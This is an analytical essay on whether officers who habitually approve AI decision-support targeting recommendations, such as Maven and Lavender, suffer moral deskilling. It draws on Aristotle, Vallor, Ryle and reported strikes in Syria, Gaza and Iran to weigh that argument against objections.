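# Moral deskilling of military decision-makers who habitually approve machine recommendations

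## What an officer does when approving a machine's target recommendation

Moral skill is practical know-how in judging and acting well. Moral deskilling is the loss of that skill, or the failure to develop it, because a technology or procedure has removed the practice that sustains it. Writers on military ethics have taken up the idea because armies now use decision-support systems, software that sorts information and proposes targets or other actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. They worry that an officer who spends years approving such recommendations might lose the ability to judge a killing without them, or might never gain it.

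Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that a commander who keeps deferring to software can lose practical wisdom, even if the software makes the decisions more accurate. Aristotle used *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, to mean the trained capacity to judge what is right to do in a particular situation. No known study has tracked the moral judgement of targeting officers over time, so the claim rests on argument and on evidence from other kinds of work. Both depend on what the officer used to do and does now.

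### One target, from detection to assessment

In the military, targeting is the whole process of finding something to attack, attacking it and assessing the results. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps rehearses this process in exercises. Soldiers find potential targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. Analysts then assess the damage. The Corps does this with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017.

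Early Maven software was in use over the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, on the night US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reconstructs what happened to one vehicle about 300 metres away. A farm labourer named Barakat and two friends were in it, on their way home from an olive press.

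The process starts with collecting data, and most of the American surveillance that night pointed at the compound. People merged the feeds from different sensors before software could do it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, includes an estimate by Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, that getting the data together took 97 per cent of the time and left 3 per cent for analysis. Cukor is not a neutral source. But if he is even roughly right, most of what the software removed at this step was drudgery, along with a little judgement about which source to trust and which report was out of date.

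The software then identifies a candidate target. At Barisha, Maven's image-recognition software detected the vehicle, which human observers had missed. On a present-day Maven screen, such a detection appears inside a yellow box on the live video. An analyst without the software had to notice the vehicle unprompted and decide that it deserved a second look. That noticing is partly a matter of moral perception, which means noticing the morally important features of a situation before deliberating about them. The yellow box marks only a vehicle, so whoever looks at it has to think of the possibility of three men with coffee and pumpkin seeds. Still, Barisha is an awkward example of a machine displacing human judgement, because no human had seen the vehicle and nobody would have faced the decision without the software.

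Once a target is detected, a Maven user can select it, compare the available aircraft or guns by time to strike, distance and fuel, and have an algorithm rank them. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer, worries more about software that ranks the targets themselves. A commander whose staff present several plausible targets can choose among them and ask what was left out, but a commander shown a single "best" target, with the alternatives already filtered out, can only approve or decline it. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other available evidence, because here the commander is not shown the alternatives.

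Talbert's own evidence is an anecdote, and he presents it as one. In a training exercise, software monitoring hotel cameras lowered the priority of the feed that showed a lightly disguised role-player slipping out of a side exit. An analyst later rewound the footage by hand and recognised the role-player's walk.

A person approves or rejects the proposal, and at Barisha the ground commander called in the attack. Formally, this step has hardly changed since the days of paper files, but the person deciding has now built, or watched others build, less of the case. An officer who assembled the file knows where the evidence is weak, while one who receives a finished proposal has to work that out from the screen, ask, or take the proposal on trust.

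Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and tearing off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven can store damage assessments and pass them between staff, which ought to make this last step, assessing the damage, easier than it was. This is also when an officer finds out whether the judgement was good, and an officer who never finds out has little to learn from. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, a problem that existed before the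 software.

### What the law leaves to judgement

An officer who approves a target is also applying law. The main rules are in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept the core of these rules as binding customary law.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the *Guardian* that a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities. Software can measure things that bear on this, such as who phones whom or how often someone changes address. One of the officers in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation of Israeli targeting software, asked whether a man who helps Hamas but takes no salary from it is an operative, and whether a man who left it is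 still one. Sensor data can't answer these questions, so somebody has to decide what counts as membership. Whoever sets a numerical cut-off makes that decision for everyone on the list at once.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander can count or at least estimate the people in a building, but there is no common unit for comparing their deaths with the death of a junior fighter. The commander therefore has to judge whether the harm would be excessive, using the information available before the strike.

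Precautions in attack are the duties of care that apply before and during a strike. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A person must also judge how much checking is feasible while an aircraft runs low on fuel, so the length of a review is a legal matter.

An army can take these verdicts away from its officers without any software. Two of the sources in +972 Magazine describe a fixed allowance in the first weeks of the Gaza war of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, with no case-by-case weighing. Under such a rule, an officer only checks the expected toll against the limit. The limit was also unusually high. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that he had needed special permission from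 the head of US Central Command for a strike with an expected toll of 15. The IDF denies that it approves strikes by category and says its procedures require an individual assessment of each target. If the sources are right, a staff policy removed judgments of proportionality from their daily work, and they say it suited the new software because it saved time.

### Lavender and Maven in use

According to +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Three widely cited numbers from their investigation all come from the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and some are better supported than others.

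Four of the officers said that some 37,000 people had been marked as suspected militants. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. described this figure as a peak, since the total changed with the rating the army used as its threshold. When the army lowered the threshold, the list included police officers and civil defence workers. By the officers' account, the error rate of about 10 per cent comes from the army's own check, in which intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had identified Hamas affiliation correctly in 90 per cent of cases. That is the rate of wrong names on the list, not of wrong strikes, and there is no reason to expect it to hold after the army lowered the threshold.

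The 20-second figure comes from B. alone. B. used that time to make sure the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups have no women in their ranks, and did dozens of these checks a day. The check on collateral damage was separate. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human". Sixty such reviews take twenty minutes, so one officer's workload can hardly be the only reason they were so short. B. explained that the staff made fuller checks at first but stopped after seeing that the system was right most of the time.

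In Israel's earlier wars, an officer had to complete a process the army called incrimination before it would authorise killing a particular person. The officer cross-checked the evidence that the man held senior rank, and found out where he lived, how to reach him and when he was at home. Officers did this for a few dozen people. Nobody had ever done it for tens of thousands of junior ones, so here, as at Barisha, some of the machine's work replaced no earlier human judgement. B. was not sure that human judgement would have been better, and trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

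The IDF contests nearly all of this. It says that it uses no AI system to identify operatives or predict who is one, that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives oblige analysts to examine targets independently. Officers may not always follow those directives, but that would explain only some of the disagreement. +972 Magazine also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the colonel heading an Israeli military AI centre described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold. It is hard to call that simply a database, although the colonel also insisted that people make the decisions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the Israeli military's systems.

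The American numbers have more identifiable sources, but they concern output. The goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour goes back to the 18th Airborne Corps. The Corps' own account, Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, mentions a "1,000 Decisions an hour exercise" in June 2023 and says its purpose was to make sure the Corps' data were ready. A year later, Probasco reported that army leaders hoped to reach the goal, and explained that a decision could mean dismissing a target as well as choosing one. Probasco also found that about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a cell of 20 had to make all 1,000 decisions, and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. This calculation only gives a sense of scale, because nobody in the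 Corps has proposed that arrangement and the goal may assume many more people.

Maven's largest use so far came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes the 1,000 figure to *The Washington Post*. Without naming a source, O'Connor gives 13,000 targets after a month, which comes to about 430 a day.

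Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, stated the official position on the human role in a post of 11 March, reproduced in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he wrote, adding that AI tools could turn work of hours or days into seconds. His statement leaves open how long a person looked at each target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small", but this is an outside expert's assessment, not a measurement.

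On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor relays press reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outdated intelligence could have misled an officer working from a paper file just as easily. The Pentagon has not published the findings of its inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed.

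### From the machine shop to the targeting cell

The idea of deskilling comes from the study of factory work. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the classic account, argues that managers separate the planning of work from its execution, moving the planning into an office and leaving simple operations to the shop floor. With a numerically controlled machine tool, for example, a programmer works out the cuts in advance. The machinist, who once read the drawing and decided how to make the part, loads the metal and watches. Braverman thought employers wanted this because unskilled workers are cheaper and easier to control. Later sociologists objected that he had generalised too far, and that new machinery often created skilled work elsewhere.

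Both the thesis and the objection fit targeting fairly well. The person who sets the threshold still exercises judgement about who counts as a militant, while the officer at the screen receives the result. The motive differs, since armies want speed more than cheap labour. Even so, Braverman would have recognised the attitude of the Israeli intelligence commander who called people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, in a 2021 book quoted by +972 Magazine. After Braverman, the philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the concept of deskilling from craft to moral skill.

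An officer's judgement can fail after long use of such a system for quite different reasons. Skill decay is the decline, through disuse, of an ability a person once had. Imagine an intelligence officer who built target files by hand for years and has since spent five more approving finished ones. The network goes down, the officer has to build a file from raw reports again, and misses that the suspect has given his phone to his son. Earlier in the same career that would have been the first thing to check. (According to B., phones that had changed hands caused most of Lavender's mistakes.)

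Failure to acquire means never forming an ability because the aid was there from the start of training. A lieutenant who learns the work on Maven has no earlier competence to lose. Without the ranked list, the lieutenant may not know what to ask, and a refresher course will not help because it assumes the skill was once learned.

A disengaged person makes less effort but keeps the ability. This best describes B., whose fuller checks shrank to one, and another officer in the same investigation, who added some 1,200 names to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he said, it seemed "a serious decision". Since he could see that afterwards, he probably still had the ability to see it at the time but did not use it.

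Lavender is the most famous case in this debate, but its short duration also makes it a poor example of skill decay. Most of the officers date the wholesale adoption of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, while one, E., remembers the mass bombing of junior militants ending after a week or two. These dates conflict, but on either account the practice was new, and trained skills rarely fade from disuse so quickly.

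To tell whether officers' judgment has decayed or they have only disengaged, a researcher would have to take the software away, give them time and a reason to judge for themselves, and compare the results with how they judged before they had it. Disengaged officers should recover almost at once. Officers who trained on the software have no earlier judgments to use, so they would have to be compared with colleagues who learned without it. According to CSIS, Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, but no such test on any of them is known.

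## The argument that habitual approval erodes practical wisdom

Without such a test, the case for moral deskilling rests on a theory of how people learn to judge well. Most writers who make the case take that theory from Aristotle.

### Aristotle on habit and experience

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates virtues of intellect, which people owe mainly to teaching, from virtues of character, which they owe to habit. Nobody is born with a virtue of character. A stone can't be trained to rise by throwing it upwards ten thousand times, but people do change with practice. They become builders by building, lyre players by playing the lyre, and just by doing just acts. Practice can also make them worse, since bad lyre players also become bad by playing. On this view, an officer who does the same thing dozens of times a day is forming a character, whether or not the army intends it.

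Aristotle considers the objection that nobody could become just by doing just acts if only a just person can do them. He answers that a pupil can produce a correct sentence by luck or at someone else's suggestion, but becomes a grammarian only when the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar. Virtue demands more, because the person must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character. An officer who approves a lawful strike because the software proposed it has so far done the right thing only in the way the pupil does. That is no disgrace in a beginner, whom a good teacher gradually stops prompting, but an officer may work with targeting software for a whole career.

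Curzer (2023) argues that learners do not become virtuous just by repeating the right act. They must also repeatedly practise perceiving, feeling, desiring and choosing well, though virtue ethicists sometimes write as if these abilities would follow automatically from the act. If this is right, an officer could correctly approve thousands of machine recommendations without getting any better at perceiving targets.

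In Book VI, Aristotle argues that a learner needs experience as well as rules because practical wisdom concerns action, which always takes place in a particular situation. Someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will do better at curing people than someone who knows that light meats are healthy but not which meats are light. Aristotle adds that the young can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because it takes time to become familiar with particulars. Similarly, a lieutenant can learn the rule of proportionality in an afternoon and still not realise from the washing on a roof that the house is full of children.

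Deliberation has to stop somewhere, and Aristotle thinks it stops in a kind of perception, like seeing that a figure is a triangle. He advises listening to experienced people even when they can't prove what they say, because experience "has given them an eye". The philosopher Jacobs (2023) adds that this perception depends on fluency with moral concepts. An officer with no working idea of help given under duress will mistake a shopkeeper who helps out of fear for a willing supplier.

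*Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells a story from Afghanistan that shows how such perception can catch what a rule misses. It comes from a book by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004 Scharre's sniper team was watching the border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six came up the trail with some goats. She was scouting for the Taliban. By Scharre's reading of the law, she was a combatant and the team could lawfully have shot her. Nobody suggested it, then or when they later discussed what had gone wrong with the mission. Software that sorted people by their function in an armed group might have classified her correctly and still given no indication that it would be wrong to shoot her.

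### Vallor's argument, premise by premise

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) based a warning about armies on this account of moral learning. She wrote four years before Project Maven began, mostly about armed drones, robots and cyberdefence. She doesn't lay out her argument in steps, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can have a moral virtue without the moral skill that belongs to it.
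2. People acquire moral skill only through repeated practice, in which they learn from their mistakes and more expert people correct them.
3. Approving or vetoing a proposed use of force takes a narrower skill than deciding on one.
4. Automation takes away most of the deciding and leaves officers the approving.
5. Nobody is competent to overrule a decision without having made decisions of the same or a similar kind.

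An army that relies on human approval as its safeguard therefore uses up the expertise that makes the safeguard work and no longer produces more of it.

The least controversial of these claims is that virtue needs skill. Annas (2023), a philosopher who has long compared virtues with skills, holds that people learn both through the same kind of education in how to act. Curzer objects that virtues can't be skills, because skills are morally neutral. Vallor can accept this, since she treats skill only as a necessary part of virtue. An officer who knows exactly what a decent person would do may not do it, or may do it only to get promoted. Skill is still necessary, because an officer who means well but lacks it will do harm.

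In a 2015 paper that Hovd quotes, Vallor calls moral skill a "scaffold" on which virtue may or may not take hold, and describes virtue as skill in moral judgement joined with moral motivation. Separating skill from motivation is useful for research because a psychologist could test whether officers can pick out the morally important features of a target file without also testing whether they care about them.

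Vallor uses honesty to explain how practice builds skill. A child starts by copying someone honest. Over time the child sees for itself why honesty is good, and learns whom to tell the truth, when, and how much of it. Learners need someone to copy, and Vallor doubts that a machine could fill that role, because it reacts and reasons too differently from a human being. She also doubts that ethics textbooks could. The 2015 paper goes further, ruling out simulators and claiming that soldiers learn military virtue only in actual war. The argument doesn't depend on so strong a claim, and Hovd rejects the claim because it separates military virtue from ordinary virtue.

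### Whether approving is a narrower skill

Vallor gives two reasons for thinking that approving takes less skill than deciding. Some weapons leave their operator a fraction of a second for a veto, and one person may have to supervise dozens or hundreds of drones at once. She writes that such supervisors could have less room for discretion than air traffic controllers, though we might like to imagine them as wise judges. A 2012 US policy promised that people would keep control of robotic killing, but Vallor thought that shrinking decision times and automation bias could make the promise hollow.

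Both reasons apply less well to a decision-support system. Lavender did not require anyone to decide in twenty seconds, and an army could order its staff to take longer. If approval is narrower even when the officer has plenty of time, there must be another reason.

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom, which people use to command what should be done, from understanding, which they use only to judge what someone else says about such matters. He adds that understanding is neither having practical wisdom nor acquiring it. An officer who reads a finished proposal is using understanding in roughly this sense. The fit is imperfect, because an approval is also a command, and because Aristotle thinks the same people generally have both capacities. But perhaps they had both in his day because the men who judged other people's advice also ran households and cities.

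A defender of the software could cite Aristotle in its favor. An officer at a screen may see more cases in a month than an older colleague saw in a career, and Aristotle argues in Book VI that practical wisdom requires experience of particulars. Whether this counts as experience depends on how much the officer learns about each case. B. checked only that each target was a man. An officer who spent ten minutes on a full file, and later learned who had been in the building, might well gain practical wisdom by approving recommendations. The premise is therefore plausible for hurried approval without feedback, but much weaker for approval in general.

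Vallor anticipates a different reply, that soldiers seldom have time for deep moral reflection anyway. She agrees, and thinks this makes skill matter more, because expertise lets a person see the right course quickly without working through principles. Not every commander has this expertise, but she fears that nobody in the chain of command will have it.

### The algorithm that ranked terrorists

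In Vallor's paper, the example closest to today's decision-support systems is an algorithm that ranks the most valuable targets in a terrorist network. Researchers at West Point's Network Science Center designed it with US Army funding. It tended to favor mid-level lieutenants over senior commanders, and its designers suggested that it might assess a target's value better than people do. An army could act on the ranking with a drone or send special forces to capture the target, so the example doesn't depend on automated weapons. Vallor imagines armies relying on similar software to decide whether to kill or capture, when to strike and with what. Officers might become technicians who ensure that the algorithm's decisions pass correctly down the chain of command.

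Automating a military judgment can remove moral practice without anybody intending it. Whether to target a lieutenant or a commander is mainly a military question, but an analyst who has to argue for one of them reads about both, and may learn that the lieutenant lives with his parents or has begun talking to a mediator. An Israeli officer who incriminated a suspect by hand could hardly avoid learning something about the suspect's family. Once software is used to choose between targets, analysts no longer have to read about them.

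All this assumes that officers used to do the fuller work, which was not so for the junior militants on Lavender's list.

### Who can overrule a machine

Vallor uses cyberdefence to illustrate the need for a competent supervisor. Suppose that software detects an intrusion into a government network and prompts a person to approve a counterattack. Vallor asks how that person could become qualified to refuse if people no longer make such decisions themselves. She points out that most theories of expertise require repeated practice of the action, with a chance to learn from success and failure.

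The 2015 paper, as Hovd quotes it, says that a supervisor must have more experience and practical wisdom than the supervisee. This is hard to accept, because appeal judges overrule trial judges who may have more years in the courtroom, and it is unclear what it would mean to have more practical wisdom than a computer program. The 2013 version requires only experience of similar decisions, which is enough for the argument.

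If the premises hold, the damage should come late. The first officers to approve machine recommendations spent years building files by hand, so they can recognize a weak one, and an army that tests its software with them will get reassuring results. Their successors learn the work by using the software. Human review weakens as a safeguard only as these successors take over, perhaps a whole career after the army bought the system.

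The argument also explains why officers might fail to acquire moral skill better than it explains why they might lose it. Vallor mostly asks where officers will learn the skill, and much less often how they would lose it. Aristotle remarks that practical wisdom, unlike a merely reasoned state of mind, cannot be forgotten. He does hold that actions can destroy a virtue as well as build it, but he means wrong actions rather than inaction. So habitual approval would erode an experienced officer's wisdom only if it were itself a bad practice and not just the absence of a good one.

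### Why the loss would matter

Vallor has two independent reasons for concern about moral deskilling. The first is that moral skill has value in itself. Many people regret the decline of handicrafts even when the factory product is as good, because they value the human ability to make beautiful and useful things. She argues that moral skill is far more valuable than any craft. A world in which soldiers no longer knew how to fight decently would be worse for it, even if machines produced equal or better results.

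No casualty figures could confirm or refute this claim. Aristotle takes a similar line. He asks why people should become practically wise if they could simply obey someone who is, as patients obey a doctor, and part of his answer is that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing. He adds that people who do what the law requires unwillingly, or without knowing what they do, are not yet just. The comparison with handicraft is awkward because people who buy a hand-thrown bowl pay for the potter's skill themselves, whereas civilians might be harmed for the sake of an officer's practice.

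The other reason is that the loss would cause harm. In Vallor's account, ideals such as honour and compassion restrain soldiers from hurting civilians, and allow enemies who respect each other as professionals to show some restraint. They also give soldiers a moral context for brutal acts, which helps them stay sane, and allow a society to welcome its soldiers home. She contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the indifference and hostility that met those returning from Vietnam. Where armies abandon the ideals, as in Cambodia, Rwanda and Srebrenica, distrust and fear can last for generations.

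These massacres are good evidence that military virtue matters, but they are no evidence that approving targets on a screen destroys it, because none of them involved anything like that.

Vallor says that whether a technology deskills its users is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. She notes that scholars stopped talking much about deskilling because computers seemed to upgrade as many jobs as they degraded. She also sees openings for moral upskilling, or using technology to give people more or better practice in moral judgement. And she concedes that armies can deskill their officers without new technology, by teaching them to follow legal templates and decision trees instead of reasoning. The fixed allowance of civilian deaths that Israeli officers described would be such a template. Anyone who found weak moral judgement among users of Lavender would therefore have to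 work out whether the software or the allowance had caused it.

### Approval as a bad habit

Ringquist and Thompson treat deferring as a practice in its own right, which an argument about experienced officers needs. They write that repeated deference shapes character as much as repeated independent judgement does. The danger for commanders and their staffs is less in getting help from a machine than in "the habituation of unreflective acceptance". Officers who repeatedly accept proposals without thinking reinforce this habit even when the proposals are good.

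They also warn against the opposite fault, since a commander who routinely ignored useful tools would lack prudence. Their concern is with unreflective acceptance, which is harder to define than it seems. An officer might study the system's record, decide to trust it on artillery positions, and check everything else by hand. Ringquist and Thompson would presumably approve, since they want users to know when software deserves reliance. But this officer no longer examines individual artillery positions, and Aristotle thought people learned to see what a situation requires by looking at individual cases.

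Ringquist and Thompson offer little evidence that staff officers form such habits. They describe Israel's use of software in Gaza to show how fast targeting has become, but explicitly decline to judge whether it deskilled the leaders involved.

They go wrong, I think it is fair to add on Aristotle's behalf, in one further step.

They use *akrasia*, Aristotle's word for weakness of will, to describe the temptation to take the quick answer. A weak-willed person judges one course to be better but takes another, like someone who lights a cigarette after resolving to quit. An officer who believes the software's advice is sound and follows it may be gullible or careless about evidence, but he is doing what he judges best. B.'s colleagues seem to have been in this position when they dropped their fuller checks.

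Ringquist and Thompson try to close the gap by reading Aristotle as tracing weakness of will to incorrect opinions as well as to desire. But someone who acts on an incorrect opinion is mistaken rather than weak-willed. In the line they quote in support, Aristotle is reporting what people say about the practically wise, not giving his own view.

Some officers would be weak-willed in the full sense, such as one who thinks a file deserves another ten minutes but approves it because the shift is ending. But that officer still sees that the file needs checking, so their moral perception is intact and the problem is closer to disengagement than to deskilling. Officers who skip enough checks may eventually stop noticing when one is due. That would be deskilling, and Aristotle's account of habit explains it without appealing to weakness of will.

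### Authority, routine and the wrong question

The Turkish legal scholar Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, combines Vallor's argument with H. C. Kelman's 1973 account of three factors that lead people to take part in sanctioned massacres. Under authorization, people stop judging for themselves because an authority has already approved the act. Routinization breaks killing into small technical operations, so nobody is prompted to consider the whole. Dehumanization strips the victims of their individual identity. Güneysu expects successful software to become an authority in Kelman's sense, with soldiers treating its proposals like orders from a seasoned veteran. Güneysu also expects it to dehumanize the dead by reducing them to figures in a database.

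The article is mainly about weapons that select and attack targets on their own, though it extends the argument to decision-support systems. Kelman's factors explain well why people might stop using their judgement, but not why they would lose it, since someone who had merely handed judgement over to an authority could presumably take it back. To argue that people lose it, Güneysu relies on Vallor and on studies of civilian work such as nursing. To critics who call Vallor's forecast speculative, Güneysu replies that other sectors have documented deskilling and that armies will naturally repeat the pattern. Another critic, Nigel Biggar, expects soldiers to become "differently skilled". Güneysu answers that a downgrade is also a difference, but this doesn't establish that a downgrade will happen. The idea of a deskilled moral agent had already appeared in Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War*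 (2021), and Güneysu draws on Schwarz's work for the claim that fast systems push their users into moral reasoning based on speed and optimization.

Güneysu also claims to find early signs of moral deskilling among Israeli soldiers in Gaza. The evidence is press reports about Lavender and accounts of soldiers mocking the dead or filming demolitions. Güneysu names other possible causes, including harsh rules of engagement and the army's culture, and calls for more research into how much AI contributed. Blowing up buildings is also very different work from approving targets at a screen, so the demolitions provide almost no evidence about the people who approve targets.

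Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, writes about political leaders who decide whether to go to war or launch a limited strike, not officers who approve targets. He argues that leaders need a "tragic sensibility", an awareness that foresight is limited, that uncertainty never goes away and that unchecked ambition is dangerous. Software looks attractive for these decisions because the just war tradition, the long-running body of thought about when and how war can be justified, requires leaders to estimate the chance of success and the risk of escalation. But success has no common measure. For Ukraine, it might mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state.

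Libya is Renic's most telling case. In 2011 a good model would have correctly predicted a quick military victory for NATO over Muammar Gaddafi's government. The country then fell apart, and slave markets appeared on its coast. Renic fears that leaders will get accurate answers and stop checking whether they asked the right question. A ranked list similarly gives a targeting officer no reason to ask whether a man on it needs to die at all.

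The argument is less secure as an account of how wisdom erodes. Renic's main precedent is the American reliance on statistics and body counts in Vietnam, which required no AI. Leaders also decide on war too rarely to form much of a habit, although limited strikes are more frequent. He answers that digital interfaces can train users into patterns of action, and that people already tend to act when they would do better to wait, like goalkeepers who dive for a penalty instead of standing still. He mentions Lavender as a warning but admits that the parallel is imperfect.

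### The premises that need evidence

Philosophers can argue without data about whether virtue requires skill and whether moral skill has value in itself. The other premises imply predictions that could turn out false.

The argument is sound only if officers accept most recommendations without judging them. If they often investigate or refuse, the habit that Ringquist and Thompson describe never forms. Approving a recommendation must also exercise less moral skill than making the decision, even when the officer has time and learns the results. A researcher could study this by giving the same raw reports to people who have spent years approving files and people who have spent years building them, then comparing what each group notices.

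The argument also requires that, without practice, moral skill fades in experienced officers or fails to form in new ones, rather than simply going unused. It requires too that the rest of an officer's life, including exercises, legal training and ordinary dealings with other people, does not make up for the missing practice. The analogy with lyre players is weakest here, because a lyre player who gives up the lyre has no other way to practise, while an officer still makes moral decisions every day.

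Finally, the argument requires that people who have never made a kind of decision themselves be worse at catching a machine's mistakes than people who have. This is probably the easiest premise to test, because employers other than armies also ask newcomers to supervise work they have never done by hand.

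## The objection that moral character does not fade like a skill

Several philosophers doubt that a person's moral character declines when they stop making hard moral decisions, in the way that a lyre player's skill declines without practice. They can cite Aristotle in support, even though the case for moral deskilling mostly relies on him.

### Forgetting the difference between right and wrong

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people cannot forget practical wisdom. He uses this claim to show that practical wisdom is more than a reasoned state, but he doesn't defend it, as if any reader would grant it. He does explain how people lose good judgement through pleasure and pain. Pain won't change anyone's mind about the angles of a triangle, but it can ruin a person's judgement about what to do, because he no longer sees the end he ought to be acting for. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval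 theologian who based much of his ethics on Aristotle's, agreed. *Remembering what is right* (Doyle, 2020) quotes a passage in which he writes that the passions corrupt practical wisdom, whereas forgetfulness does not directly take it away.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle tried to explain this in a 1958 essay, "On Forgetting the Difference Between Right and Wrong". He imagined a man who says he once learned the difference but has forgotten it. Ryle found this ridiculous and wondered why, since people forget other important things. Dougherty (2020), in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, points out that Ryle's question differs slightly from Aristotle's. Aristotle's is a psychological question about why good people tend to stay good, while Ryle wanted to know why the man's claim makes no sense.

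Ryle's explanation is that learning right from wrong includes learning to care about it. Many pupils learn to play tennis without learning to love the game. In Ryle's view, though, a man who could label every act correctly but did not mind which ones he committed would never have learned the difference between right and wrong. Ryle thought that people can stop caring, but that nobody would call this forgetting. *An Inculcated Caring* (2022), a chapter on his view, quotes his comparison with languages, in which someone whose Latin has gone rusty has lost some equipment, but someone who has become less conscientious is a somewhat changed person.

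If moral character does not fade like a skill, an officer who has approved targets for ten years has not forgotten that it is wrong to kill children. If the officer no longer minds, something must have changed him, but lack of practice seems an unlikely cause.

Even if this objection is right, an officer's character could still deteriorate. Ryle warned readers not to take him to mean that moral knowledge is indelible. He allowed that people stop caring, so ten years of approvals might still make an officer callous, even if, on his argument, we couldn't call that forgetting. Aristotle suggests in Book I that happy people spend their lives in virtuous activities more continuously than in anything else, and that this is why people don't forget them. If so, virtue lasts because people practice it, and an officer who has given up the practice could not count on keeping the virtue.

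### Caring without noticing

Dougherty reports a sharper objection to Ryle from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. She asks why, if caring is only one part of knowing right from wrong, a person couldn't forget the other part.

An officer can care as much as ever about sparing children and still fail to recognise one on a thermal camera, where people appear as pale smudges. A colleague who has watched hundreds of hours of such footage recognises a child because one smudge keeps running back to a taller one. The officer, who for years has seen only finished proposals, counts two adults. Aristotle observes that a person deciding what to drink can go wrong by not knowing that heavy water is bad, or by not knowing that this water is heavy. Ryle showed at most that nobody can forget the first kind of knowledge. An officer can sensibly admit to having lost the second kind, for example by saying that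 he used to be able to tell a funeral from a rally on these screens and no longer can.

In the same article, Aquinas also allows that forgetting can hinder practical wisdom, because its commands rest partly on knowledge that people can forget. He adds that the experience practical wisdom needs comes from both memory and practice in commanding well.

A critic could answer that reading thermal images is a purely technical skill. Hovd similarly writes that soldiers may have to learn new practical skills as technology changes, but that this does not stop them recognising right and wrong. He is surely correct about some cases, since a wildlife photographer might pick out a child in a thermal image as well as any officer could. Other cases are harder to sort because they also depend on what the viewer is looking for. To realise that two men carrying a third may all have stopped fighting, someone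 needs to know how wounded men move and also has to be looking for a reason not to shoot. A course in image analysis could restore the first ability but probably not the second.

Hovd also doubts that moral skill can be separated from virtue as neatly as Vallor suggests. Vallor relies on Aristotle's list of what a virtuous act requires, which starts with knowledge. Hovd replies that a list of requirements doesn't describe how the mind is structured. In Aristotle's psychology, virtue shapes what a person perceives, so an officer who still had the virtue would still see what matters. That seems true up to a point. A conscientious officer will look at the screen longer and ask more questions, but he may still be unable to identify a smudge on it.

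### Whether virtue is a skill at all

Aristotle thought that moral character does not fade like a skill, and Book VI of the Nicomachean Ethics contains one of his reasons. In an art, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs by accident, but in matters of practical wisdom the deliberate error is worse. Playing a wrong note on purpose does not make someone a worse pianist, whereas an officer who knowingly approves an unlawful strike is worse than one who approves it by mistake.

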